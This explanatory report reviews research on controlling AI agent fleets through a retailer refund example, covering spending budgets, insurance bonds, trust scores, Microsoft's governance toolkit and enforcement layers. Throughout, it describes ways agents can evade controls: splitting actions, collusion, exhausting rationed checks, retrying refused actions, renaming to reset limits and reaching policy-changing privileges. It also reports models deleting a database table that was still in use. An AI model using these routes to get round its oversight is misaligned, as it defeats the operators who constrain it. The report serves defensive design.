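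The irreversibility budget's perfect record is also due in large part to the test's design. The researchers calculated the charge from the same distribution that generated the losses. The software charged 52% of each order's value while the company lost 25% on average, so the average loss would have had to double to reach the limit.

The comparison with other controls is more informative. A circuit breaker that halted purchases once losses reached the limit let them rise to 1.03 times that limit when losses were reported immediately, and to 2.2 times when they were reported 50 steps late. When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the local checks let all of it through, while the shared account let through $459,000. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, pricing by type allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value. That ratio fell to 1.2 as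 the types became more alike.

The company lost orders in exchange for this safety. All the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of those during it did, and later orders had to wait until the limit reset. Allowing a limited number of approved exceptions restored 93% of the later orders and added $75,000 of exposure. When a rogue workflow shared an account with a legitimate one, the legitimate workflow completed 48% of its work. Giving the rogue workflow its own smaller limit raised that to 89%.

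### What "correctly charged" assumes

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler claim that the irreversibility budget kept every "correctly charged" run within the limit. This guarantee requires reliable identities, a single up-to-date balance, software that counts a repeated confirmation only once, and charges from a trusted source. Even then, it covers only the recorded charges. To limit real losses, the charges must also reflect what the company can recover, including when many actions go wrong together.

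The researchers then broke these assumptions on purpose:

| What went wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| The charges were half what they should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also cut average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software raised its charges after five steps | 39% |

Raising the charges ten steps late was no better than not raising them at all. The fall in recovery is a plausible danger because the same event that makes agents act together can also make their actions harder to undo. For example, if 50 agents buy too much of the same part, the company has to resell it when nobody needs it.

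The researchers examined 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks to see whether agents do act together. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. This is good evidence that agents behave alike, but it doesn't show how their losses are related, because nobody lost any money in the benchmarks.

They mainly deal with uncertain prices by setting them too high. When the software charged four times the right amount, only 5% of the proposed business went ahead. A company would notice that quickly, but it might not notice charges that were too low until it suffered losses.

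A budget that charges each action at a high percentile of its possible loss can miss rare errors. If 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, the 95th percentile of the loss on a single refund is zero. Software that used this as the charge would allow any number of refunds, although ten of them have a 9.6% chance of including at least one error. This percentile measure is called value-at-risk, and the researchers acknowledge that it can be unreliable when losses are added together. They mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or $40 for each $200 refund. The retailer is more cautious and counts the full $200 against the budget, as though every refund were wrong.

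### Bonds and insurance

An irreversibility budget limits losses but does not compensate the people who suffer them. Customers often have little other protection. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. The researchers propose that an agent's provider put down a deposit to back specific promises, such as that the agent will email only listed addresses.

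*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which is mainly for agents that handle a customer's money. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents Recourse, a design that uses a bond to pay for damage such as deleted database rows.

| | Who puts up the money? | What triggers payment? | When may the agent act? |
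|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | The agent's provider | A verifier finds that recorded actions broke a promise, or the provider fails to supply the records within three days | The deposit doesn't restrict individual actions |
| Agentic Risk Standard | The customer pays a premium, the provider posts collateral, and an underwriter covers the rest | An evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers | After the parties agree on cover, or a person accepts the full risk |
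| Recourse | The agent's operator or a guarantor | Signed records show a loss that remains after an attempted repair | When the unused part of the bond covers the largest possible payout |

Hua, Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The customer pays a $0.20 premium and the provider posts $1 as collateral, leaving the underwriter with $9 at risk. Ignoring its other costs, the underwriter breaks even if one job in 45 loses the whole $10.

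In a simulation of database failures, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and refusing actions that would have caused harm accounted for the other 1,332. The bond therefore reduced uncompensated harm slightly more by limiting what agents were permitted to do than by paying for damage. An ordinary escrow account run by one company did equally well, so Recourse's smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and release the money, matter only if the parties don't trust whoever would otherwise hold it.

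The bond, set at ten times the largest payout, covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. Losses also rose about fivefold when claimants exaggerated and nobody challenged their claims.

Detecting broken promises is harder than the overall results for verifiable agent insurance suggest. The system detected violations in 64% of the runs that contained them and raised false alarms in 7% of the others. But most of those detections came from AgentDojo, where the researchers had written promises to fit known attacks, such as a ban on one particular phishing link. On customer service tasks, which are closer to the retailer's, the detection rates for the two models tested were only 16% and 19%. These rates rose to 63% and 58% when the agents had a tool for recording customers' consent.

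The payment in this scheme depends on the broken promise, not on the size of the loss. A customer could therefore trick the agent into breaking a promise and collect the money. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it. They also acknowledge that a dishonest provider could break promises to itself and empty the deposit before real customers could claim.

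*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing credits and forfeit them for violations, but leaves the design for later. A deposit gives the provider a reason to be careful, but it may not change how a language model acts, so the incentive has to work through the people who choose the model and its permissions.

### When a price becomes a permission

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices each action before it runs by comparing it with a safer one, such as recording a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. The action may run if its price fits within the remaining reserve. On database tasks, no destructive command ran with reserves of up to 6,250 units. At 6,500, a table deletion priced at about 6,400 fit within the reserve. Agents then ran a destructive command in 53% of runs, and the average loss was almost as high as without controls.

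A budget therefore blocks an action only while its limit is below the amount assigned to that action. If the retailer used one account for refunds and deletions and raised its limit for the Christmas rush, it could accidentally allow a table to be deleted. Separate accounts for money, data and other kinds of harm would prevent this.

Prices can also fail when an agent divides an action into smaller ones. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund had a price of 675 units, so a reserve of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons had a price of zero each, and all of them went through. The solution is to calculate the price from the customer's total over a period:

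price = 1.5 × (total − $50)

Ten coupons then use 675 units of the budget, the same as the refund. The software must calculate the total for the whole group before approving any coupon, or the first few would still go through.

Price can also determine when human review is worthwhile. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, recommend intervening when the expected reduction in losses is at least as large as the extra cost. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and a review catches every error but costs the retailer $1.50 in staff time. Reviewing a refund then saves 1% of its value on average, so review is worthwhile for refunds of $150 or more.

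This rule needs a good estimate of the risk, which insurers don't yet have. Xu and colleagues found no history of settled claims for AI agents, so they relied largely on simulated customers and on losses calculated by their own rules. Their method cut the average pricing error on the simulated customers from $17,700 to $569, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform on real claims. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, its risk score ranked failures only modestly better than chance (0.637, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1). They recommend insuring an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because insurers can't compare cases otherwise.

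Insurance also works poorly when everyone has a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers that each normally lose $100 a year, but a faulty model update has a 1% chance each year of costing every one of them $20,000. Premiums equal to the expected loss would bring in about $299,000 a year, and the bad year would cost $20 million. Adding more retailers would not help. Xu and colleagues suggest payout limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support for such losses.

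### Harm that money can't repair

Bindschaedler and colleagues separate harm that software can reverse, harm that a bond can compensate for, and harm that their scheme excludes. Software can reverse an edit to a file if an earlier version was saved. A bond can compensate for a deleted table with a slightly old backup if the parties can measure the missing rows and agree on a price for them. The scheme excludes leaked data, physical damage and irreversible transfers because nobody can reliably undo them or limit their cost in advance.

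This seems too strict for small transfers. The retailer may never recover a mistaken $200 refund, but a $200 payment would fully make up for it. If a customer's home address leaks, however, the retailer could pay her but couldn't make a stranger forget where she lives, and it has no sound basis for setting the amount beforehand.

Chen similarly argues that no budget can put a price on reversing a commitment to a third party. Yet in the airline test, the budget allowed bookings of this kind once the reserve reached 750 units. If Chen is right, the software should never allow the agent to make such a commitment alone, however large the reserve.

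A ban is better than a high price for harms like these. The refund agent has no reason to delete the customer table, so it should have no tool that can. When a legitimate task does require deletion, the software can require a person's approval, or hide the data for 30 days before erasing it. The delay makes most mistaken deletions reversible and costs little more than storage.

### An allowance for thieves

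A limit can also look like permission to spend up to it. An ordinary day's refunds come to at most about $13,300, leaving $6,700 under the limit. A thief could take that much every day, about $200,000 a month, without triggering any controls. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attack spread over three periods, resetting the limit each period let 72% of the attack through.

Agents may also use the room that a larger budget gives them. In another of Chen's tests, three models had to clear out a database table that looked unused but was still in use. When the reserve was large enough to allow deletion, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted the table in all five trials, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. The higher limit no longer protected the table, but it didn't necessarily encourage the models to delete it, since models also caused losses when they had no limit.

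Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would make the software stricter as an account fills up, for example by assuming larger losses or sending more actions to staff. The retailer could also add a monthly limit. Even if every claim succeeded, 10,000 refunds of average size would cost $400,000, but the daily limit allows $600,000 over 30 days. In such a month, the thief could take the remaining $200,000. A monthly limit of $450,000 would reduce that to $50,000.

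## How do identity, reliability and spending controls work in one system?

Before the retailer pays a refund, its software has to combine what it knows about the agent's authority, its past errors and the money that remains. The policy function of Kaptein and colleagues gives such decisions a general form. In symbols, it is

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, *P* its path so far, *s*\* the proposed action and Σ the organisation's state, kept in a record that all its agents share. The result is the probability of breaking one particular rule.

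Each of the retailer's controls uses different inputs. The identity check uses *A*, which includes the agent's owner, purpose and tools, and a fingerprint of its configuration. A rule that the agent must ask the courier before paying uses *P*. The error record and the remaining allowances belong in Σ, because all 40 copies share them. Kaptein and colleagues use Σ for other facts, such as which agents have seen confidential data, but an organisation can add the error record and allowances.

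They combine the results of all the rules into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the rules are independent, the score is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. A single result of 1 makes the whole score 1, so once the day's refund money has run out, the refund cannot go through, however well the agent has behaved. Depending on the score, the software allows the action, pauses it for advice or human approval, or blocks it.

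The formula works less well when many rules each return a low value. Twenty rules that each return 0.03 produce a score of 0.46, even if the same harmless detail triggered all 20. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend logging a new rule's results for a while before enforcing it.

The scores also need to be calibrated probabilities. Kyvvu, a company to which two of the paper's authors belong, has built a system on this design, but so far it lacks the data to calibrate the scores and treats them as measures of seriousness. That undermines the paper's proposed limit for a whole fleet, which caps the expected number of rule-breaking tasks at any moment. If the cap were 0.1 and 40 copies of an agent were each running a task that scored 0.005, the total would be 0.2 and the software would have to stop half of them, though the paper doesn't specify which half. If the true risk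 were 0.001 per task, the total would be only 0.04 and none would need to be stopped.

Spending controls have to change Σ to reserve money, but a policy only reads it. Unless the software checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, two copies of an agent can spend the same money, as with the delivery checker's two helpers. Kyvvu's shared record can lag slightly behind events. Its designers consider this good enough except when many agents act at once, which happens every day at the retailer.

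### One refund from request to record

Suppose copy 17 proposes a $180 refund on order 4471. The retailer has already paid $12,450 in refunds that day and reserved $400 for others in progress.

| Step | What the software does | Result | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the chain | Checks signatures, expiry times and withdrawals from the manager to copy 17, and copy 17's fingerprint | Valid | Refuse |
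| 2. Check permission | Compares the refund with the effective limit, the order and the card, and looks for a courier lookup in the path | Limit is $200, details match, lookup done | Refuse, or ask for the lookup |
| 3. Read the error record | Looks up audited errors on claims above $100 | No clear evidence that more than 0.5% are wrong | Escalate |
| 4. Reserve money | Adds $180 to the day's total and compares it with $20,000 | Total is $13,030, of which $580 is reserved | Escalate |
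| 5. Act | Sends the payment with its own identifier | Provider accepts it | Keep the reservation and ask the provider |
| 6. Settle | Moves $180 from reserved to paid | $12,630 paid, $400 reserved | Keep the reservation |
| 7. Record | Completes the log entry | Saved | Pause new refunds |

The reservation comes after the error record because an escalated case may wait hours for a staff member. If 50 cases of $180 each waited with their money reserved, $9,000 would be unavailable to other customers. However, the earlier checks go out of date during the wait, so once somebody approves the refund, the software has to verify the chain and permission again before it reserves the money.

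Although recording is the last step, the software has to start the log entry before it pays. Otherwise, a crash just after step 5 would leave no record of the $180. The software can log that it is about to pay, then complete the entry after settlement.

Kaptein and colleagues would record the agent, the path, the shared state, the proposed action, the score and the decision, along with the version of the rules. An auditor could then rerun the rules and get the same answer, which is why they insist that a rule always return the same result for the same inputs. A language model that judges refunds isn't guaranteed to do that, so they treat its verdict as another step in the path, which a fixed rule then takes as input. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* adds a log whose entries are cryptographically chained, so that changing an old entry leaves evidence. Such a log can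 prove that the software followed its rules, but not that a $180 refund was the right decision.

The balance check uses current information, but the error record depends on audits that may be weeks old. If a faulty update reached copy 17 this morning, it would still pass step 3 on last month's evidence. The fingerprint in step 1 can prevent this if it changes with the update, because the software can then treat copy 17 as a new version with no error record and refer its large refunds to staff.

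### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's free, open-source Agent Governance Toolkit is probably the fullest published combination of these controls. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes separate packages for identity, for checking actions before they run, and for reliability targets and circuit breakers, among others. A more technical post, *Agent Governance Toolkit* by mosiddi (2026), explains how they fit together. Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a human sponsor, and it can pass on only permissions it holds.

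Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1000. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps producing evidence of good behaviour, so an agent that has been idle for long enough loses its privileges. The score places the agent in one of four privilege rings, an idea borrowed from the way processors separate an operating system from ordinary programs:

| Ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
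|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Anything, including changing policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, in an isolated environment |

New agents start in Ring 3. Every ring limits each agent's running time, memory, processor use and request rate. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, its safety indicator falls below 99% and the toolkit restricts the agent until the indicator recovers.

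The design combines identity and reliability well, but it doesn't meet all of the retailer's needs. The resource limits that mosiddi lists don't include money, and they apply to each agent separately. In one example, an agent may make 100 calls a minute, so 40 copies could make 4,000. The policy engine is also stateless, so it is easy to run on many machines, but each request has to include its own context. The retailer would have to keep the shared refund total somewhere else.

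The 99% threshold happens to match the retailer's target but applies to a different measure. Refunding a customer who secretly kept the parcel doesn't break any policy, so an agent could get a fifth of its refunds wrong this way and still have a perfect safety indicator.

Ring 0 is a more serious weakness because an agent with a high enough score can change policies. Good behaviour can therefore give an agent control over the rules used to judge it. Operators can redefine the rings, and the retailer should make sure that no agent can reach Ring 0.

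Published thresholds also vary. A Japanese guide to the .NET version, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, starts Ring 2 at 500 instead of 400. An agent with a score of 450 could therefore use its standard tools under the 400 threshold but not under the 500 threshold.

Microsoft reports that 99% of policy checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds, but its announcement doesn't describe the hardware or rules used to measure this. A refund check that has to fetch the shared balance from another machine would usually take longer.

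The toolkit is also changing quickly. In April, mosiddi described version 3.0.0 as a public preview. NuGet, the package library for Microsoft's .NET platform, lists version 4.0.0, last updated on 29 May 2026, and still labels two companion packages as previews. The specification for the rings, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), was a draft in May. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* advises companies to wait for the packages to stabilize before committing to it in production. That seems sensible for the whole system, though a company could try the policy engine by itself.

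### Four layers, and how they fail together

The CASE framework of Telukunta and colleagues arranges controls by scale. It has four layers, each based on an established field:

| Layer | Field | A matching control at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | A $2.00 limit that software outside the model enforces |
| A group of agents | Complex adaptive systems | Separate allowances, so one group can't use up another's |
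| Agents and their supervisors | Cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback | Escalations that include a summary and a proposed decision |
| The whole fleet | Site reliability engineering | An error budget, and a separate identity for every agent |

Telukunta and colleagues argue that a company can't secure these layers one at a time, because a failure in one makes the others harder to control. In their invented example, an agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records the supposed theft in a shared store. Other agents read the note and lock accounts. Staff receive thousands of plausible tickets instead of one report of a mistake, while the dashboard shows every agent as healthy.

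Identity and spending checks alone would miss this failure, since each agent has permission to lock accounts and locking one costs almost nothing. A limit on total lockouts across all the agents would catch it early, as would a label on each shared note showing its source and certainty.

The framework also predicts that making agents easier to launch will make them harder to supervise. Forty agents form 780 pairs, and 80 form 3,160. Somebody has to know which pairs interact, even if few of them do.

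### Rationing the checks

Checking every action as thoroughly as possible would be slow and expensive. In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose ArbiterOS, a design that treats the language model as an unreliable processor and controls it with conventional software. Each project has a "Reliability Budget", which is how much effort the project will put into avoiding failures, not how many failures it allows. For example, if one model checks another's work and reports less than 80% confidence, the software can require a stricter check or a person's decision.

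In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a working prototype, Arbiter-K. Their design has five levels of checking: none, simple rules, a small language model, a leading language model, and a person. Each session has limits on computing cost and remaining risk. The software chooses a level based on how much of the Reliability Budget is left and how serious the action is.

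The retailer's error record can help set the level. A $1.50 review of a $180 refund pays for itself when 1% of large refunds are wrong, but not at the target error rate of 0.5%.

Rationing checks this way creates a new attack. Someone could make an agent propose many harmless actions that look serious, use up the effort available for checks, and then get a harmful action through with only a cursory check. The retailer should therefore set a minimum check for each type of action and escalate when too little effort remains for that check.

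Wen and colleagues tested Arbiter-K by replaying 1,914 dangerous steps from recorded attacks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, blocked 6% of them with its own rules and 93% with Arbiter-K added. But the share of safe actions it allowed fell from 93% to 89%. A similar fall at the retailer would mean about 400 more false denials a month, which would take staff about 20 hours to handle at three minutes each.

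Checks on single actions blocked as many dangerous steps as the full system did, so checking how actions relate to each other added little in these tests. This is mild evidence against the claim that agents need path-based rules, although recorded attacks may end in unusually suspicious actions. The tests didn't cover the Reliability Budget, so they don't show whether rationing checks works.

### New names and old records

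If a limit is attached to an agent's name, restarting the agent under a new name can reset it. Suppose each copy of an agent has a $2.00 limit. Copy 17 spends $1.90 on a case and crashes, and the system starts copy 41 to finish it. Copy 41 can now spend another $2.00 on the same case. Nine restarts could accidentally bring the total to $20. The retailer should attach each limit to what it protects, so the model allowance belongs to the case and the refund limit belongs to the company's account.

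The error record should belong to both the agent's configuration and its owner. The 40 copies tend to fail together, so a mistake by one copy is evidence about all of them. But Kaptein and colleagues require an agent to register again whenever its instructions or tools change. If its error record also started again, someone could erase past errors by making a trivial edit to the instructions.

The old version's errors shouldn't count against a new version forever, though, because the update may have fixed them. The retailer can still count errors from earlier in the month against that month's error budget, since customers have already suffered them, without counting the old version's successes as evidence that the new one is reliable.

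Delegation could hide errors in a similar way. Kaptein and colleagues leave open whether a sub-agent's violations should count against the agent that delegated the work. If they don't, the refund agent could improve its record by handing its hardest judgements to sub-agents. The retailer should count each wrong refund once in the total and list every agent that contributed to it.

It also helps to keep proof of identity separate from evidence of good conduct, because an agent can prove who it is and still have a poor record. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual internet draft, uses one set of tiers for how well an agent's identity has been verified and a separate score for its behaviour.

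### Earning trust on easy work

New agents in Microsoft's toolkit start in Ring 3, where they can only read, and are expected to earn further permissions. But reading orders correctly for a month is poor evidence that an agent will judge refunds well.

Recovery after a restriction has the same weakness. Suppose an agent has violated policy in 3 of 200 actions, so its safety indicator is 98.5%. If every action counts equally, 100 harmless lookups bring the indicator back to 99%, even though the agent hasn't retried the kind of work where it violated policy.

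An agent could also exploit this on purpose. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan ways around their controls, which they considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face four months later makes that assumption hard to defend now.

The agent's authority to approve large refunds should therefore depend on evidence of how it handles large refunds. It can provide this evidence without paying anyone, by proposing decisions on large claims that staff decide independently. To show that its error rate is probably below 0.5%, it would need about 600 correct proposals in a row. With 1,000 large claims a month, this would take 18 days, and a single error would extend the trial.

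A person should also approve any increase in an agent's authority. In an internet draft by Sato, an agent's record only produces recommendations, and people decide whether to raise or lower its authority. Reductions should be automatic, though, because a failing agent can do a lot of damage before a manager reads a recommendation.

### Retries after failures and refusals

Retries can greatly improve reliability for little money. If a courier lookup costs $0.10 and fails at random one time in ten, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9% and the average cost from $0.10 to about $0.11.

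If the courier's system is down, however, all three attempts fail. A day's 333 cases would cost $100 instead of $33, and none of the attempts would succeed. The retailer should charge every retry to the case's allowance and use a circuit breaker to stop retries by all the copies at once. It should also measure how often the first attempt succeeds, because a service that fails one time in ten can still have a 99.9% success rate after retries.

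The software should treat a refusal differently from a failure. In the OpenClaw tests, Arbiter-K blocked 93% of dangerous actions. If a hijacked agent submits ten versions of a forbidden action to a check with that block rate, and each independently has a 7% chance of passing, at least one gets through 52% of the time. After a second refusal on the same case, the software should stop accepting new versions and call a member of staff.

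When Arbiter-K blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason so that the agent can continue instead of starting again. Wen and colleagues calculated that the text before the blocked step, all of which the agent could reuse, made up 58% to 74% of the full run, depending on the benchmark. The message to the agent took about 250 to 300 tokens. They did not measure how often agents went on to finish the task. Detailed explanations also help a hijacked agent find wording that passes the check. The message could instead give the agent a next step, such as asking staff, without revealing the exact rule.

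### When a control stops a transaction halfway

Suppose a customer is waiting for a replacement parcel but decides she would rather have her $180 back. The agent has to cancel the parcel, pay the refund and email her. If a spending limit stops the agent after it cancels the parcel, she has neither the parcel nor the money.

Reserving enough money for the whole sequence prevents this when only money can run out. In a combined system, the agent can also lose its authority halfway through, perhaps because its trust score fell after a mistake in another case. Microsoft's toolkit can respond to a failed step by running compensating actions in reverse order, but restoring the parcel also requires permission, which the agent may have just lost.

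The retailer should therefore have ordinary software, with its own permission and reserved money, finish or undo a transaction. The permission can be very narrow, such as allowing the software to restore only a parcel that this transaction cancelled. If the agent ran out of money, the software can finish the refund. If a manager withdrew the agent's authority because its refunds looked suspicious, the software should restore the parcel and escalate the case.

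The order of the steps also matters. The retailer can restore a cancelled parcel while the item is in stock, but it rarely recovers a card refund. If the parcel is cancelled first, the retailer can usually correct a mistake before it issues the refund.

### One score or several limits?

A single trust score is convenient, especially between agents that don't know each other. In one of mosiddi's examples, an agent cooperates only with agents that score at least 700. But when a score combines identity, spending and correctness, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

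Suppose an agent has a perfect identity record and never overspends, which earns it 1000 points for each, but its poor refund decisions earn it only 300. Using mosiddi's thresholds, its ring depends on how the company combines the three numbers:

| Method | Score | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 767 | 1 |
| 60% weakest number, 40% average | 487 | 2 |
| Weakest number only | 300 | 3 |

The middle method comes from Telukunta and colleagues, who use it to grade how well companies govern their agents. They chose it because an average can hide a missing layer of control. It only partly solves the problem, since a company with three perfect layers and no controls in the fourth would still score 0.30 out of 1, enough for the second of five levels.

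Separate limits are better for deciding whether an action may go ahead, because no control can replace another. Kaptein and colleagues' score is consistent with this for hard limits, because one certain violation is enough to block the action.

A combined score is more useful for choosing which cases to review. The retailer could use one to decide which refunds staff should audit first, because a misleading score would then waste a few minutes of their time rather than lose $180. The retailer should still choose some audits at random and calculate the agent's error rate from those, since a sample of suspicious cases would overstate it.

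## Where should the limits be enforced, and what should happen when a check fails?

The retailer could put the checks on a refund in the agent's instructions, in a library inside the agent's program, in a gateway that tool calls pass through, in the operating system or cluster that runs the program, or in the payment service that receives the request. Checks closer to the model have more information about what the agent is trying to do, but a faulty or hijacked agent can interfere with them more easily.

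| Place | What a check there can see | What it can stop | Main cost | What the retailer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Whatever the model reads | Nothing for certain | A few tokens per call | The model |
| Library in the agent's program | The plan, the history and each proposed call | Calls made through the library | Separate work for each agent framework | All the code in that program |
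| Gateway | The agent, the user, the tool and its arguments | Any call that has to pass through it | An extra network trip, and a service that must stay up | The gateway, its rules and the network settings |
| Operating system or cluster | Files, processes, connections and changes to the cluster | Anything outside an approved list | Setting up isolation, which slows some programs | The operating system and its administrators |
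| Receiving service | The request and the service's own records | Any request it receives | Changes to the service, or a supplier's cooperation | The service, and the identity attached to the request |

The code freeze at Replit was an instruction in the prompt. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a check that relies on the model is weak against an attacker, because planted text that misleads the model can defeat the check and cause the forbidden action at the same time. Instructions still help when there is no attack, since an agent that knows about the $200 limit will waste fewer calls proposing $350 refunds.

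### Can a library govern the program it runs in?

Many governance products are libraries that developers add to the agent's own program. Zou and colleagues object that such a library shares a trust boundary with the agent, because all the code in a program can generally reach the same memory and credentials. They quote Microsoft's description of its toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Their alternative, AgentKernel, is a layer outside the model's reach that controls all of the agent's access to models, tools and storage.

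The objection is strongest for coding agents, which write and run their own programs. It matters less for the refund agent, which can only request a few fixed tools. A customer's message can mislead the model, but it can't rewrite the library that checks the model's requests.

Libraries are also easier to adopt, and Zou and colleagues concede that they work with a broad range of agent frameworks. A library can read the agent's plan and history, which a gateway often can't. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, rates a library's ability to intercept actions as "strong", a gateway's as "moderate" and an outside observer's as "weak". These ratings don't contradict Zou and colleagues' objection, because they concern how early and how fully a check can intervene, while the objection is about whether the check will hold if the agent's program misbehaves.

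Zou and colleagues say that AgentKernel could be a library, a gateway or a separate program beside the agent, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the same resources. Where the credentials are kept therefore matters more than the form of the check. If a separate program holds the payment credential and makes its own checks, a failure in the library doesn't let the agent pay by itself. The retailer can start with a library and add these outer layers later.

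A library or gateway can check what an agent asks a tool to do, but not what the tool's code does afterwards. The operating system can monitor every file the code opens, but it can't distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one. AgentKernel's design combines the two kinds of check. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool needs, then has the Linux kernel restrict the tool, and any program the tool starts, to that list.

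This is a sensible design, but Zou and colleagues have not formally verified its guarantees. The Linux feature they rely on has limited support on macOS and Windows, and whoever installs the system has to close off the agent's other routes to its resources.

### A gateway, and a second check on arrival

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a layout for agents that maintain Kubernetes clusters, designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent can connect to the gateway, one model provider and the service that looks up network addresses, but it has no route to the cluster's control interface. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make the changes.

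Suppose an online checkout starts returning errors. One agent reads the logs and writes a summary. A second agent, which never sees the raw logs, proposes restarting the checkout. Because the checkout is serving real customers, the gateway holds the request until an engineer approves that exact restart. A tool server then sends the change to the cluster, which checks it again before applying it.

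The gateway can check which user began the task and which tool the agent chose. The cluster has less information about the task, but every change has to pass through it. Its ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but forbidding zero copies takes a further rule, called an admission policy. In Podala Narasimha's example, the gateway and the cluster both block attempts to reduce the checkout to zero copies, so a mistake in one set of rules isn't enough to shut it down.

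Keeping two sets of rules consistent takes work. The paper's table of permissions lets agents make changes in a development environment without approval, but its sample gateway rules would block a restart there, because they cover restarts only in production and deny anything they don't cover. The sample admission policy covers accounts in the agents' part of the cluster, but changes are normally made under the tool servers' accounts. The architecture as described requires rules for both sets of accounts, so an operator would need to extend the sample policy.

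Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and acknowledges that these layers can't determine whether a permitted restart is wise. The agent must also send data to the model provider, so any confidential data in the model's input leaves the cluster.

The retailer could use the same layout. Its 40 copies of the agent would reach the outside world through the gateway, except for calls to the model and address lookups. The gateway would check that the agent had asked the courier, and the payment service would check the amount, the order, the card and the day's total. This layout would protect against a broken check, but not necessarily against a wrong limit. If both services read their limits from one file, a single typing error could make the limit wrong in both, so a different person should set a separate limit for the payment service.

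### Seven points at which to intervene

A gateway can monitor an agent only when the agent calls a tool. Tallam identifies seven points where a system could intervene. One part of his architecture makes the decision, and four others carry it out through the network, the identity system, the machine running the agent and the data stores.

| Point | A check in a refund case |
|---|---|
| Plan formation | Does the plan include asking the courier before paying? |
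| Context retrieval | Will the agent fetch only order 4471, or the customer's whole history? |
| Tool selection | May this agent use the refund tool at this stage? |
| Argument generation | Do the amount, order and card match? |
| Action commit | Are the permission and the reserved money still valid as the payment leaves? |
| Output return | Did the provider pay the right amount, and is its reply fit for the agent to read? |
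| Audit emission | Is the record complete before the software seals it? |

Action commit is the last point at which the retailer can stop a payment instead of reversing it. Almost all agent software allows a check there, because action commit coincides with the tool call. Few systems allow a check at plan formation, which Tallam considers the most valuable point because the software can evaluate the whole sequence of actions before any of them happens.

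He proposes measuring a system by the share of the seven points it covers, so one that checks only at commit would score one in seven. This measure undervalues the commit check for the refund agent, since a bad plan costs the retailer little until the refund is paid. For an agent that handles medical records, context retrieval may matter more, because once the model has read the wrong patient's file, the software can only try to stop the information from spreading further.

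### Six responses besides yes and no

Most policy engines only allow or deny a request. Tallam adds six responses:

| Response | What the software does | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the action until some condition is settled | The manager's permissions changed seconds ago, so the payment waits while the software reads the new ones |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to someone with more authority | Audits show too many errors on claims above $100, so staff decide a $180 claim |
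| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | The customer attaches a bank statement, so the agent may email only her for the rest of the case |
| Modify | Changes the action before it takes effect | The agent copies a card number from a message, and the software substitutes a reference to the card that paid |
| Defer | Allows the action only if something happens by a deadline | The refund goes out if the warehouse scans the returned parcel by 5 p.m. |
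| Roll back | Returns to an earlier point and undoes what it can | The courier's late reply shows that the parcel arrived, so the software cancels the unspent store credit |

Pause and defer are hard to tell apart because both wait for a condition. The main difference is that defer always has a deadline. The retailer could replace both with a single "wait" response that always has a time limit and a next step, such as escalation.

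The list also lacks a plain refusal, which Tallam treats as a pause that never ends. That works in theory, but the customer needs an answer, and a payment that waits forever could keep its money reserved. A working system should include allow and deny as well as the other six.

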